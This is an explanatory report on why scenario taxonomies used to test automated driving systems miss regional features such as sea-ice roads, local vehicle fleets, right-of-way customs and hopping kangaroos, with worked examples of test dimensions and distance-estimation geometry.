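# Regional Gaps in Test Taxonomies for Automated Driving: Animals, Driving Customs and Infrastructure

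## Scenario taxonomies and four ways they can fail to fit a country

An automated driving system is a set of sensors, computers and software that does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. Driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking, only supports a human driver, who stays responsible throughout. An automated system may have nobody ready to correct its mistakes, so its makers must show before release that it can handle the traffic it will meet. In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for such systems. They require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A later notice from the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on approving vehicles with these systems. The draft cannot count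 as adopted until a six-month period has ended.

No test programme can reproduce everything that happens on real roads, so testers work from scenario taxonomies, which are structured lists of what can vary, such as road layouts, signs, road users and weather. Engineers wrote many of the best-known taxonomies with the roads, laws and crash records of a few countries in mind, mainly in Europe and North America. An automated driving system can pass every test drawn from such a taxonomy and still encounter something in another country that the taxonomy doesn't include.

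### Why testers use scenarios

Manufacturers validated driver assistance more or less by driving cars a very long way, on test grounds and public roads, and counting what went wrong. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) argued in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* that this method is too expensive at higher levels of automation. Serious crashes are so rare per kilometre that a convincing statistical case needs an enormous distance. Researchers call this problem the "approval trap", and Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*, give it as the reason for choosing safety-relevant situations on purpose instead of waiting for them to occur.

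*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) restates the standard definitions of a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario as the development from one scene to the next. In practice, a scenario is a short stretch of traffic, described by the road, the road users, their movements and the conditions. A scenario with criteria for passing and failing is a test case, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020).

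### What the lists contain

The scenarios that matter depend first on where the system is supposed to work. Its operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which its makers designed it to work. *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024) describes Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as taking over only on the Autobahn, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnel. The system handed control back to the driver in heavy rain, a snowstorm or heavy fog, or at a construction site.

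Statements like these need a common vocabulary, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), the international standard numbered ISO 34503, sets out a hierarchy of terms for them. It applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 on the industry's scale of automation, where the system drives by itself but only within limits. (A level 5 system would work everywhere, so its ODD has no limits to describe.) The hierarchy has three top-level headings. The draft from the year before, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), fills them roughly like this:

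- Scenery elements: things with a fixed position, such as zones, the drivable area and junctions
- Environmental conditions: weather, airborne particles, lighting and data connectivity
- Dynamic elements: other traffic and the vehicle itself

The drafting committee distinguished the ODD from the "target operational domain", meaning the real conditions in the place of use, and accepted that no practical ODD definition will cover all of those conditions. Users of the taxonomy may add their own attributes. A manufacturer that names a broad attribute also claims all the predefined sub-attributes beneath it, so an unqualified claim to handle rainfall includes heavy rain. If the system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, the manufacturer has to specify the ODD at that finer level. Anything with no entry in the taxonomy is neither claimed nor excluded until somebody adds it.

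ISO 34503 describes the limits of a system. The six-layer model, a German scheme, sorts the contents of a scenario. It began with four layers, grew to six around the motorway research project PEGASUS, and Scholtes and colleagues then extended it to towns. The layers are:

1. Road network and traffic guidance objects
2. Roadside structures
3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2
4. Dynamic objects
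5. Environmental conditions
6. Digital information

Scholtes and colleagues distinguish entities, which are the things in the scenario, from properties, which are attributes that can take a value, such as a vehicle's speed or a building's size. They leave goals, values and norms out of the model because it is meant to describe only what an observer could physically see. The model is still in use. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) starts from the PEGASUS layers to derive 21 driving behaviours, then derives families of test scenarios from those behaviours.

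### From a list to a single run

Menzel and colleagues describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence in an agreed vocabulary. Their example is a car following a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A logical scenario replaces each term with quantities and gives each quantity a range. "Curve" becomes a radius, "lane" a width, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range, which is necessary before a simulator can run it.

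Each feature that the tester decides to vary is a test dimension. Take a pedestrian crossing with three of them (the figures here are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy):

| Test dimension | Range | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's walking speed | 0.5–2.0 m/s | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 |
| Distance from the car to the pedestrian's path when the pedestrian leaves the kerb | 25–55 m | 25, 35, 45, 55 |
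| Rain | 0–10 mm/h | 0, 2, 10 |

Four times four times three makes 48 runs. The car passes a run if it does not touch the pedestrian.

Suppose the car approaches at 50 km/h, reacts after half a second, and then brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road, 6 m/s² in light rain and 5 m/s² in heavy rain. It needs about 21, 23 and 26 metres to stop. It therefore stops short of the pedestrian's path in every run except those at 25 metres in heavy rain, where it reaches the path after 2.6 seconds, still moving at 3.5 m/s. Say the car fills the strip of road between 0.9 and 2.7 metres from the kerb. By then, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s has covered 3.9 metres and is clear of the car. One walking at 1.0 m/s has covered only 2.6 metres and is still within the strip, and the slowest walker is directly in front of the car. Two of the 48 runs fail, and both failures require a short distance, heavy rain and a slow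 walker together, so a tester who started from a mild case and changed one dimension at a time would have missed them.

### Falsification, and where it cannot look

Testers can run 48 cases, but ten dimensions with ten values each produce ten billion combinations, so testers search among them instead of running them all. Falsification is a search, usually in simulation, for scenarios in which the system breaks a safety requirement.

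*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification formally. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances, such as the pedestrian's actions and the weather, let $f$ be the simulation that turns disturbances into a history of states, and let $\psi$ be the safety requirement. Falsification looks for an $x$ whose history violates the requirement, so that $f(x) \notin \psi$. Instead of searching at random, the algorithm tries to minimize an objective, often the smallest distance between the car and anything it could hit. At the example crossing, this distance shrinks as the pedestrian steps out later and the rain gets heavier, so the search moves toward those conditions.

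*Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) tried such methods on a rules-based driving policy in a crosswalk scenario with a pedestrian. More recent tools search over more variables at once. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) first trains a simulated opponent to provoke failures, then replays its moves while a genetic algorithm varies the starting conditions. This finds failures that the opponent alone had missed.

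Even a clever search algorithm can vary only the dimensions it is given. Corso and colleagues explicitly assume that the environment and the system are fixed, so the disturbances are the only way to affect what happens. The same limit follows from Neurohr and colleagues' definition of a logical scenario as a map from a parameter space with a set number of dimensions, $X \subset \mathbb{R}^n$, to scenarios. Every failure that a search of a logical scenario can return is therefore the image of a point in $X$.

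What about the features nobody chose to vary? The simulator still gives them a value, just always the same one. The example street is flat. On a street that falls by 10 percent, gravity takes about 1 m/s² off the braking, the stopping distance in light rain grows from 23 to 26 metres, and two runs that passed on the flat now fail. A search over walking speed, distance and rain will never find them, even if it runs for a year. Nor will the usual measures of coverage give a warning, since the ones in Corso and colleagues' survey that track how well the tests fill the space of disturbances refer to the space that the tester defined. (This is a separate problem from the statistical limit on any finite number of clean runs.)

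A second restriction, which is easier to overlook, comes from the rules designers add about what is plausible. Without them, a search can produce impossible events, such as pedestrians who teleport under the wheels. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes balancing the need to provoke failures against the need to keep scenarios realistic as the central challenge of the field. One technique in Corso and colleagues' survey penalises disturbances that break a set of constraints, which is useful for making simulated drivers obey traffic laws. But where many real drivers ignore a law, penalising violations of it steers the search away from ordinary traffic.

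A search done at home can still help abroad, because if it exposes slow braking or late detection, the engineers can fix a weakness that would have mattered anywhere. Road trials do not depend on a list, but they sample only the roads where the company drives.

### Four kinds of gap

The division below is this report's own. It does not come from ISO 34503 or the six-layer model, and others might reasonably divide the cases differently.

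A category is missing when something found on local roads has no entry in the taxonomy. A tester can detect the gap by asking where to file that thing. If people at the example crossing push kicksleds (seats on long runners) in winter, and the taxonomy lists only pedestrians, cyclists and motor vehicles, there is no good place to file them. Very broad categories make the question harder to answer. Layer 4 of the six-layer model includes miscellaneous movable objects, such as balls and drink cans, and almost anything could be filed there. Such a catch-all does not count as an entry here, because it gives the tester no idea what to vary.

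A taxonomy can also have a missing property, which means that an entry exists but leaves out a feature that matters for safety. To check for this, a tester can imagine setting every listed property to its true local value and ask whether the simulated object or person would then look and behave like the real one in the respects that matter. For example, a simulated pedestrian with the right height, speed and direction but no umbrella may poorly represent pedestrians in a city where half of them carry one. A missing property is easier to fix than a missing category, because it needs only an extra property instead of a new entry, but it is harder to notice because "pedestrian" is already ticked on the checklist.

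A taxonomy can include the right dimension but give it the wrong range or frequency. The tester can check whether local measurements fall inside the tested values and occur about as often as the weights assume. Rain in the tests of the example crossing stops at 10 mm per hour, and a tropical downpour can bring several times that. If heavy rain makes up 1 percent of driving in one country and 10 percent in another, and nothing else differs, failure at this crossing is ten times as likely in the second, even though the same two runs fail. Wrong weights don't affect plain falsification, which ignores how likely a scenario is, but they do distort estimates of how often the system will fail or which failure is most likely. New local data will correct a wrong range or frequency, but not a missing property, because the test has no number for it.

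A failed frame of reference is the hardest of the four to repair. The tester's terms for describing scenarios, such as lanes, do not fit local traffic. If the crossing were a paved square with no kerb, where people and cars share the whole surface, the second dimension, the car's distance when the pedestrian leaves the kerb, would have no value. One way to detect such a failure is to ask whether two people watching local traffic could agree on a value for each term. If only the range were wrong, they would agree on a value outside the limits, but a failed frame would leave them nothing to agree on. Software can hide this failure because it will usually return a number anyway, measured from a kerb that somebody drew on the map.

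Gaps are specific to a taxonomy. A short taxonomy may have no category for a particular animal or vehicle, while a longer one may have the category but lack a property needed to describe it.

### A borderline case: roads on sea ice

In February 2026, Estonia's Transport Administration opened a 17-kilometre road across the frozen sea between the islands of Saaremaa and Hiiumaa because ice was disrupting the ferries (Euronews, *Ice road opens between Estonia's Saaremaa and Hiiumaa islands*, 2026). ERR News' *New ice road opens between Vormsi and mainland Estonia* lists the unusual rules for driving on ice: drivers must keep 250 metres behind the vehicle in front, leave seat belts unfastened, never stop, and drive either below 25 km/h or between 40 and 70 km/h. Between 25 and 40 km/h, a vehicle can create a wave in the ice that helps to break it. Visit Estonia's *Guide to driving on ice roads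 in Estonia* adds that the ice must be at least 20 cm thick to carry a car.

FAME's *Drivable area surface* (2025), a glossary entry based on the British specification PAS 1883:2020, sorts road surfaces into loose, segmented and uniform, and lists "icy" only as a surface condition. (That specification fed into ISO 34503, according to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025).) A tester can still classify a sheet of ice fairly easily, as a uniform surface in icy condition. The frame of reference also fits, because the road has a marked course, fixed entry points and lanes.

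Some ranges, such as following distance, would certainly need changing, but that would not be enough. A simulated car could still drive at 30 km/h all day, because the simulated road is as solid as asphalt, only with less friction. The entry has no property for how much weight the surface can bear or how it responds to a moving load, so the ice road is mainly a case of a missing property. The six-layer model could include such a property, even though its first three layers contain nothing that changes during a scenario and this road bends as the car passes. Scholtes and colleagues allow one entity to have properties in different layers. A traffic light stands in layer 1 and changes colour in layer 6, and the ice could similarly lie in layer 1 and flex in layer 4.

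The ban on stopping on ice roads fits none of the four kinds of failure. Under the ISO draft, a system about to leave its ODD hands over to a person, drops to a reduced mode or makes a manoeuvre towards a condition of minimal risk. That manoeuvre is usually a stop. A tester would pass the stop on an ordinary road, but on an ice road it breaks the rules. The error is in the pass criterion, which no list of road features contains. A manufacturer would probably just exclude ice roads, since Estonia has little more than 80 km of official ones even when all are open. But the exclusion would need a more precise term than "icy", which would also rule out every frosty street in Tallinn.

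## Where the test dimensions came from

People who write a scenario taxonomy usually start from existing documents, such as road-design manuals, police crash records, vehicle registrations and earlier standards. Each of these describes a particular place. They often state the origin openly, but problems arise later when someone in another country uses the list and forgets where it came from.

### Law and design rules

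Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017), in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, describe software that generates traffic scenes from written rules. In an earlier project on an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder, they had combined entries from a database, but many of the resulting scenes were physically impossible or made no sense. This time they used an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they can relate to one another. Software can derive every scene that such a description permits.

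The rules for road layouts come from German design guidelines. One standard motorway layout, RQ 31, has two lanes and a hard shoulder, and may also have crash barriers, an embankment and speed limits. The software builds every valid combination of compulsory and optional parts, places vehicles at set positions in the lanes, and works out which manoeuvres each vehicle could make. For example, a car can change to the left if there is a lane on that side and no other car is beside or ahead of it in that lane. Finally, the software deletes anything the traffic rules forbid, such as a truck overtaking where trucks may not.

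The finished ontology had 284 classes, 762 logical axioms and 75 rules. For a three-lane motorway with three vehicles in good weather, it produced 1,016 scenes. When Bagschik and colleagues varied only the road and its traffic rules, across motorways with two, three and four lanes, they got 652 setups. If each setup produced 1,016 scenes, the total would be about 660,000, all on German motorways where drivers follow the traffic rules.

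Bagschik and colleagues acknowledge that some real roads depart from the guidelines and that only data from real roads can show where. They also note that their software ignores vehicle size when it assigns positions, so it cannot place two motorcycles next to one truck. They recommend using the method together with real-world data. Written rules still have an advantage over recorded scenes, because an analyst who suspects that something is missing can read the rules instead of the scenes. An engineer in another country could also read the rules and replace RQ 31 with the local design manual, assuming that one exists and that the road builders followed it.

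Much of the ontology would not need replacing. Rain, in the weather layer, affects the lane's friction coefficient, in the road layer, and that relation holds in Jakarta as well as in Braunschweig. The same goes for braking distance. Many dimensions transfer in this way, although local measurements still have to set their ranges. Road layouts and the meanings of signs may not transfer, because people chose them and people elsewhere may have chosen differently.

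The six-layer model draws on German law mostly for the meanings of signs, traffic lights and road markings. Scholtes and colleagues place these in layer 1 and assume that they mean what the German road traffic rules and the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals lay down, so they need no further explanation. They also use the German sign catalogue to sort objects. For instance, the catalogue lists roadside delineators as traffic signs, so these go into layer 1 rather than layer 2 with the guardrails.

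The Vienna Convention is an international treaty, so the assumption holds well beyond Germany. But a tester who uses the model under other rules could record a sign's position, size and colour correctly and still give it the wrong meaning, or no meaning. The model lacks a property for this, which is slightly awkward because it is designed to leave norms out.

Scholtes and colleagues also consulted German rules to help define "temporary", which decides whether an object belongs in layer 3. Bagschik and colleagues had set the limit at one day. The German guidelines for roadworks also separate short jobs from long ones at one day, but a handbook on road markings has a category for temporary markings that stay longer than 180 days, and the rules for temporary buildings require a special permit after three months in the same place. Scholtes and colleagues suggested three months as a rough guide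 for roadside structures, but set no fixed limit and advised users to decide case by case. Using German rules here probably does no harm abroad.

### Crash records

Another way to build a taxonomy is to start from real crashes. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007) did this in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. They used the 2004 edition of the General Estimates System, a nationally representative database of police-reported crashes, and kept every crash that involved at least one light vehicle (a car, SUV, van, minivan or light pickup truck). That left about 5,942,000 crashes.

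For each crash, the database has codes for the type of accident, what the vehicle was doing beforehand, and the event that made the crash imminent. Najm and colleagues defined each candidate scenario by a combination of these codes. They then worked through the candidates in a fixed order, removing the crashes that matched each one so that every crash counted only once. Causes such as losing control or running a red light come early in the order. If a car skids into the one in front, the crash is therefore classed as a control-loss crash rather than a rear-end crash, on the reasoning that a device that prevents the skid would help no matter what the car went on to hit.

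The final typology has 37 entries, the last of which is "other". Najm and colleagues ranked them by number of crashes, by economic cost, and by "functional years lost", which adds the years of life that people lose in fatal crashes to the years of normal functioning that they lose through injury. The rankings can differ a great deal:

| Scenario | Crashes in 2004 | Rank by number | Rank by cost | Rank by functional years lost |
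|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead has stopped | 975,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Control loss without prior vehicle action | 529,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal crash without prior manoeuvre | 305,000 | 7 | 16 | 24 |
| Pedestrian crash without prior manoeuvre | 39,000 | 27 | 12 | 6 |

The table works out to about a month lost per animal crash and 3.7 years per pedestrian crash, so an American engineer who wants to save lives would sensibly work on pedestrian crashes first. But the animal figure is an average over American animals and vehicles. Animal crashes could deserve a much higher priority where the animals are heavier or the people who hit them are on motorcycles.

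The 36 named scenarios account for 99.4 percent of the crashes. That is impressive coverage of the United States in 2004, but it doesn't measure coverage anywhere else. Even the rarest named scenario, evasive action with a prior manoeuvre, accounts for about 13,000 crashes. A type of crash that happened only 200 times a year in the United States would be counted under "other", even if it were common in Indonesia.

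Counting only crashes that involve a light vehicle has a similar effect. The rule excludes about 4 percent of American crashes, which hardly matters. But in a city where most vehicles are motorcycles, it would exclude every collision between two motorcycles or between a motorcycle and a bus. None of the 37 scenarios mentions motorcycles, and a motorcycle that hits a car is treated as just another vehicle.

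A crash database can record only the details it has codes for. General Motors had developed an earlier list of 44 crashes from 1991 national data and samples of police reports from Michigan and North Carolina. It includes "pedal miss", in which the driver's foot misses the brake, and Najm and colleagues point out that the national database has no code for this. The older list's origins also show in its animal crash, in which a man driving home after dark in November on a two-lane country road hits a deer. The 2007 typology lists only an animal crash, without specifying the driver, month or species. That wording would suit any country, but the frequency attached to it still comes from American data.

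Some traces of the typology's origin are easy to correct. For example, it has entries for left turns across oncoming traffic, which are dangerous where people drive on the right. A tester in Australia or India, where people drive on the left, only has to notice this and change them to right turns.

Crash records leave out situations that local drivers handle without crashing, and these are often the ones that a visitor finds strange. If drivers in a town steer around the same handcart every morning, the handcart won't appear in police reports until one of them crashes, but an automated driving system might crash on the first day.

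Later test developers have reused the American list. NHTSA itself has reviewed pre-crash typologies for their relevance to automated driving systems and chose five example scenarios to examine more closely. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public leaderboard on which research teams compare their driving software. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* describes scenarios "selected from the NHTSA pre-crash typology", including control loss, a sudden stop by the vehicle ahead, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car. Version 2.1 of the leaderboard, introduced in March 2025, changed the scoring but not the scenarios.

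The selection narrowed the list in at least one respect. Animal crashes were the seventh most common entry in the typology, but no scenario on the leaderboard names an animal. An animal could count as the "unexpected entity" in one of the obstacle scenarios, but that term is a catch-all. The designers did add scenarios that have no entry of their own among the typology's 37, including one for a parked car whose door opens into the lane and one for an emergency vehicle coming up from behind. They could have added local hazards in the same way.

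They also had to supply a right-of-way rule, which crash statistics do not contain. In CARLA, the first vehicle to enter a junction without traffic lights has priority. At a German junction with neither lights nor priority signs, the driver coming from the right has priority, so the two rules conflict whenever the car on the left arrives first. A team that tunes its software for CARLA's rule could make it worse for Germany without noticing.

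People outside the United States use such a list mainly to make comparisons. Najm and colleagues explain that crash avoidance had no standard measure like the ones for fuel economy or emissions, which made claims about benefits hard to add up. Two devices that each prevent 10 percent of crashes will together prevent about 20 percent if they work on different crashes, but only 10 percent if they work on the same ones. Nobody can tell which it is without a shared list that counts every crash once. In *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2020) likewise argue that standard descriptions make tests repeatable and let researchers compare and classify scenarios automatically.

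These are good reasons, and an American list satisfies them about as well as any other for comparing how two systems perform on it. But they don't help determine whether either system is safe in Lagos.

### Vehicle fleets

Safety-rating programmes tend to pick physical objects that are common in their own region for cars to avoid in tests. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars sold in Europe, mostly tests driver assistance, so its choices do not directly govern how anyone tests an automated driving system. But its protocols are public and exact, so readers can trace a single dimension from one continent to another.

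Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (July 2026 version) normally calls for a soft dummy motorcycle with a dummy rider, but the laboratory may use a real motorcycle in blind-spot tests. The real motorcycle must be "naked" (without a front fairing or windshield) and capable of at least 80 km/h. Its wheelbase, the distance between the wheel centres, must be between 1405 and 1445 mm. According to the protocol, this range keeps the motorcycle within the mean dimensions of the most registered middleweight naked motorcycles in Europe.

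ANCAP, the programme for Australia and New Zealand, has its own version for 2026 to 2028. ANCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025) repeats the definition with the same two numbers and phrase about the most registered motorcycles, but without the words "in Europe". The first version of Euro NCAP's protocol, also titled *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions*, already contained those words, so Euro NCAP did not add them later.

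This definition matters very little in itself. It applies only to blind-spot tests, where the laboratory can use the dummy instead. The middleweight motorcycles that Australians ride may well be the same models, and a few centimetres of wheelbase are unlikely to affect whether a radar detects a motorcycle. There is also a case for keeping the numbers as they are, because a special motorcycle for Australia would make it harder to compare a car's result with its European one, probably without improving safety.

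What the definition does show is how a measurement of one fleet can turn into a plain number. A reader of the European text knows which registrations to check. A reader in Melbourne would naturally assume that the phrase refers to motorcycles in Australia, or perhaps in the whole world, and would have no reason to check anything. ANCAP handled another piece of European origin much more openly. Its preface explains that the illustrations come from Euro NCAP and show left-hand-drive cars, and that users should adapt the layouts for right-hand drive where relevant. (The targets themselves are cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, with no animal among them.)

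The motorcycle tests have a longer European history. They grew out of MUSE, a project that the French testing company UTAC led from 2017 to 2019. *Euro NCAP's First Step Toward Rider Safety with New Car-to-Motorcyclist Scenarios*, by Damon, Garcia and Palao, describes the project. The researchers used crash data for 2014 to 2016 from Italy, France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom, Greece and the Netherlands, which together accounted for 75 percent of fatal motorcyclist crashes in Europe. They grouped the crashes by what the two vehicles were doing, then weighted the countries to represent Europe as a whole. Crashes in which a car turned left across the path of an oncoming motorcycle made up 16 percent. Rear-end crashes and parallel driving made up less than 6 percent.

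These results, along with the limits of sensors and test tracks, determined which scenarios were kept. Euro NCAP's *AEB / Lane Support Motorcyclist* describes its seven scenarios as the most common crashes in Europe in which a car kills or severely injures a motorcyclist.

The project's members wanted the dummy to represent an average European rider on an average European machine. They chose the BMW R1200GS, the best-selling motorcycle in Europe in 2014 with about 18,000 sales, and gave it a male rider 180 cm tall in a black top and blue trousers. This account does not quite match the protocol, since the R1200GS is a big adventure motorcycle, not a middleweight naked one. The R1200GS also accounted for only about 2 percent of that year's registrations of powered two-wheelers, while mopeds made up 30 percent of sales.

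Damon and colleagues also cite World Health Organization figures for 2018, in which riders of powered two-wheelers made up 11 percent of road deaths in Europe, where the test was produced, and almost half of those in South-East Asia.

ASEAN NCAP, the rating programme for South-East Asia, replaced the European motorcycle with a scooter. Lamin (2025), in *ASEAN Motorcycle Target*, specifies a wheelbase of 1230 to 1280 mm so that the scooter has the typical size and shape of motorcycles in the region. The middle of that range is 17 cm shorter than the middle of the European one. The specification sets 39 dimensions in all, from the diameter of the wheels to the width between the rider's knees.

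Much of the test stayed the same. The South-East Asian rider also wears a black top and blue trousers, and the only manufacturer Lamin lists is an Austrian company. ASEAN NCAP could therefore adapt the test to its own roads without starting over, which weakens the argument that a programme must choose between a shared test and a local one. Whether the change makes roads safer is still unknown. Lamin reports no comparison of how well cars detect the scooter and the larger motorcycle, and a car that brakes for one may almost always brake for the other.

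### Standards

When a test object or list of terms works well in one place, its users often propose it as a standard, which reaches many more readers than a project report. This appears to have happened with the European motorcycle dummy. ISO (2025) publishes a standard for such targets, ISO 19206-5, which sets reference dimensions and requirements for how the dummy looks to cameras and radar. Euro NCAP cites this standard for its motorcyclist target in one place and the MUSE specification in another, which suggests that the international target is close to the European one. ANCAP uses the same two references. An Australian engineer who looks up the definition will find the ISO number first, and would have to follow the MUSE reference to learn about Italian and Greek crash data.

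The vocabulary for operational design domains (ODDs) took a similar path, from a British specification to an international standard. BSI, the British national standards body, published PAS 1883 in 2020, and it fed into ISO 34503. (BSI can produce a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.) After the ISO standard appeared in 2023, BSI (2025) turned PAS 1883 into a guide to it. The new edition omits material that the ISO standard superseded, explains the grammar of ODD descriptions more fully and adds examples.

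ISO 34503 takes some of its terms from a British document, and a manufacturer in Thailand who needs help with them may well turn to the new PAS 1883, a British guide that BSI offers free of charge. The guide is part of a programme, supported by the UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, to speed up the safe use of self-driving vehicles. Examples in a guide have no formal authority, but people new to a standard tend to copy them.

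BSI states that the earlier British content informed ISO 34503, which is a weaker claim than that the drafters adopted it, so the standard should not be read as simply a British list. BSI does not name the countries whose experts took part. Experts from many countries may have contributed closely, or a few people may have done most of the work. Even a long list of countries would not show that the standard reflects their roads, because experts can attend every meeting without bringing data from home. Publication as an ISO standard shows that a committee agreed on the terms, but testers still have to find out in each country whether those terms fit local conditions.

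Many of the terms, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour, would have been much the same whoever wrote them, and sharing them allows a regulator in Bangkok to read an ODD from London. Users can add attributes for local features, but these additions are not initially part of the shared vocabulary. If two manufacturers add the same local hazard under different names, a regulator cannot easily compare their statements. The users who need to add the most therefore lose some of the standard's intended benefit.

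Perhaps the answer is to write definitions so abstract that they don't reflect any one country's roads. De Gelder and colleagues come close to this. They build scenarios from actors, activities and events, and define an actor as any physical element that undergoes change. This definition covers trucks, goats and collapsing market stalls without referring to German signs or American crash codes.

But a scenario, in their definition, includes only the characteristics, activities and events relevant to the vehicle. They acknowledge that "relevant" is subjective and that the person who composes the scenario typically makes the judgement, which can depend on where that person learned to drive. A Dutch engineer and an Indian engineer could apply the same definitions to the same kind of street, and the Indian engineer might include a dog asleep on the road because dogs have been in the way before.

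## Kangaroos and other animals

A car can locate a dog asleep on the road fairly easily because the dog stays still and touches the ground, but a kangaroo is often moving and off the ground. In June 2017, news sites in several countries reported that Volvo's self-driving cars could not judge how far away a hopping kangaroo was. The reports were partly wrong about the cars, but the case still illustrates how a taxonomy can include "animal" and leave out what matters about the local animals.

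### What Volvo said

The first version of Volvo's animal detection concentrated on large animals because they cause the most damage and the worst injuries, according to the company's picture caption *Animal Detection*. Moose are especially dangerous because a car knocks their long legs away and the body slides over the bonnet into the windscreen. *Volvo XC60 crashes into a 793-pound moose dummy* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a test at 43 mph (69 km/h) in which a 360 kg rubber moose did this and crumbled the glass without breaking through. The dummy has no head and stands on pegs because Volvo uses it to study what a collision does to the people inside the car. It would probably be useless for testing whether a camera recognises a moose.

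At first Volvo seems to have expected that detecting kangaroos would take little extra work. In February 2013 Hakan Abrahamsson, a Volvo director visiting Adelaide, told GoAuto (2013) that the system would "of course" detect them once engineers had mapped what they look like and calibrated the system. Martin Magnusson, a senior safety engineer at Volvo, was more cautious in CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, which appeared before the new XC90 went on sale in late 2014. He considered kangaroos one of the hardest problems the team faced, because the image-processing software has to account for jumping, while pedestrians stay on the ground. Volvo's engineers therefore knew about the problem more than two years before the news reported it.

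Magnusson also explained that the system had to recognise particular animals because a car that braked for anything that moved might brake for a ball or a flying plastic bag. The detector therefore has its own taxonomy, and the car may not brake for an animal whose shape is not included in it.

In October 2015 a Volvo team went to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos beside the road (*Volvo Cars begins first ever Australian tests for kangaroo safety research*, Autocar Professional, 30 October 2015). Volvo Cars described its planned kangaroo detection as an evolution of City Safety, its existing emergency-braking system. A radar in the grille would detect moving objects, and a camera in the windscreen would help determine their direction. The car would brake automatically if a collision was imminent, but the driver would remain responsible. The engineers wanted the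 system to work at highway speeds, whereas they had designed Volvo's pedestrian detection for cities.

Twenty months later the Australian broadcaster ABC interviewed David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager. According to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*, Volvo had studied kangaroos for 18 months and still had no reliable way to detect them. Pickett said that a kangaroo in mid-flight "actually looks like it's further away" and looks closer when it lands. Digital Trends reported from the same interview that a kangaroo also has a different shape when it sits, stands and moves, so the software has to learn several outlines.

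The best-known explanation is that the system used the ground as a reference point for distance. ITS International's *Kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles* and The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) both give this explanation second-hand, in the reporters' words rather than in a quotation from Pickett. It fits what Pickett said and may well have come from the interview.

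The headlines about self-driving cars overstated what Volvo had announced. A year earlier, Pickett had told the Parliament of New South Wales' *Inquiry into Driverless Vehicles and Road Safety in New South Wales* (2016) under oath that the phrase "driverless cars" was somewhat misleading, and had distinguished the driver assistance that Volvo already sold from a planned trial of fully self-driving cars in Gothenburg. The trial cars would carry an extra layer of sensors, with radar and laser covering all directions, so they would measure distance differently from the cars on sale.

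The headlines had some basis, though. Volvo had demonstrated a self-driving XC90 in Adelaide in November 2015, and Pickett expected the company's later self-driving cars to build on its assistance functions. A weakness in those functions could therefore carry over to the self-driving cars.

Volvo does not appear to have published any test data on kangaroos, such as how many its cars failed to detect or how large the errors in distance were. Pickett's remarks are good evidence that the engineers had a problem, but not of how large it was.

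### The geometry of a hop

Simple geometry alone can produce the kind of error Pickett described. The calculation below illustrates this but does not reproduce Volvo's algorithm, which is not public.

A single camera does not measure distance directly, but on a flat road, software can estimate it from how far below the horizon an object touches the ground. If the camera is at height $h$, a point on the road at distance $D$ appears below the horizon at an angle whose tangent is $h/D$, so closer objects touch the ground lower in the picture.

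Now put an animal at distance $Z$, with its feet at height $j$ above the road. The camera is only $h-j$ higher than the feet, so the tangent of the angle is $(h-j)/Z$. Software that assumes the feet are on the road sets the two expressions equal and gets

$$D = Z \cdot \frac{h}{h-j}$$

For a camera 1.3 m above the road and a kangaroo 30 m ahead with its feet half a metre off the ground, the estimated distance is 30 × 1.3 / 0.8, or about 49 m. At 80 km/h, the time to collision appears to be 2.2 seconds instead of 1.35. The error grows quickly with the height of the feet. The estimated distance is 130 m when they are a metre up and infinite when they are level with the camera.

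A whole hop looks stranger still. Say the feet rise and fall like a thrown ball, which takes about 0.64 seconds for a height of half a metre, while the kangaroo crosses in front of the car:

| Moment | True distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 37 m | 37 m |
| Top of the hop | 30 m | 49 m |
| Landing | 23 m | 23 m |

The kangaroo seems to move 12 metres away and then approach the car at an average of about 290 km/h. Tracking software commonly discards measurements that imply impossible movements, so it might discard the kangaroo as noise. This would be reasonable if its designers had based the limits of possible movement on observations of moose.

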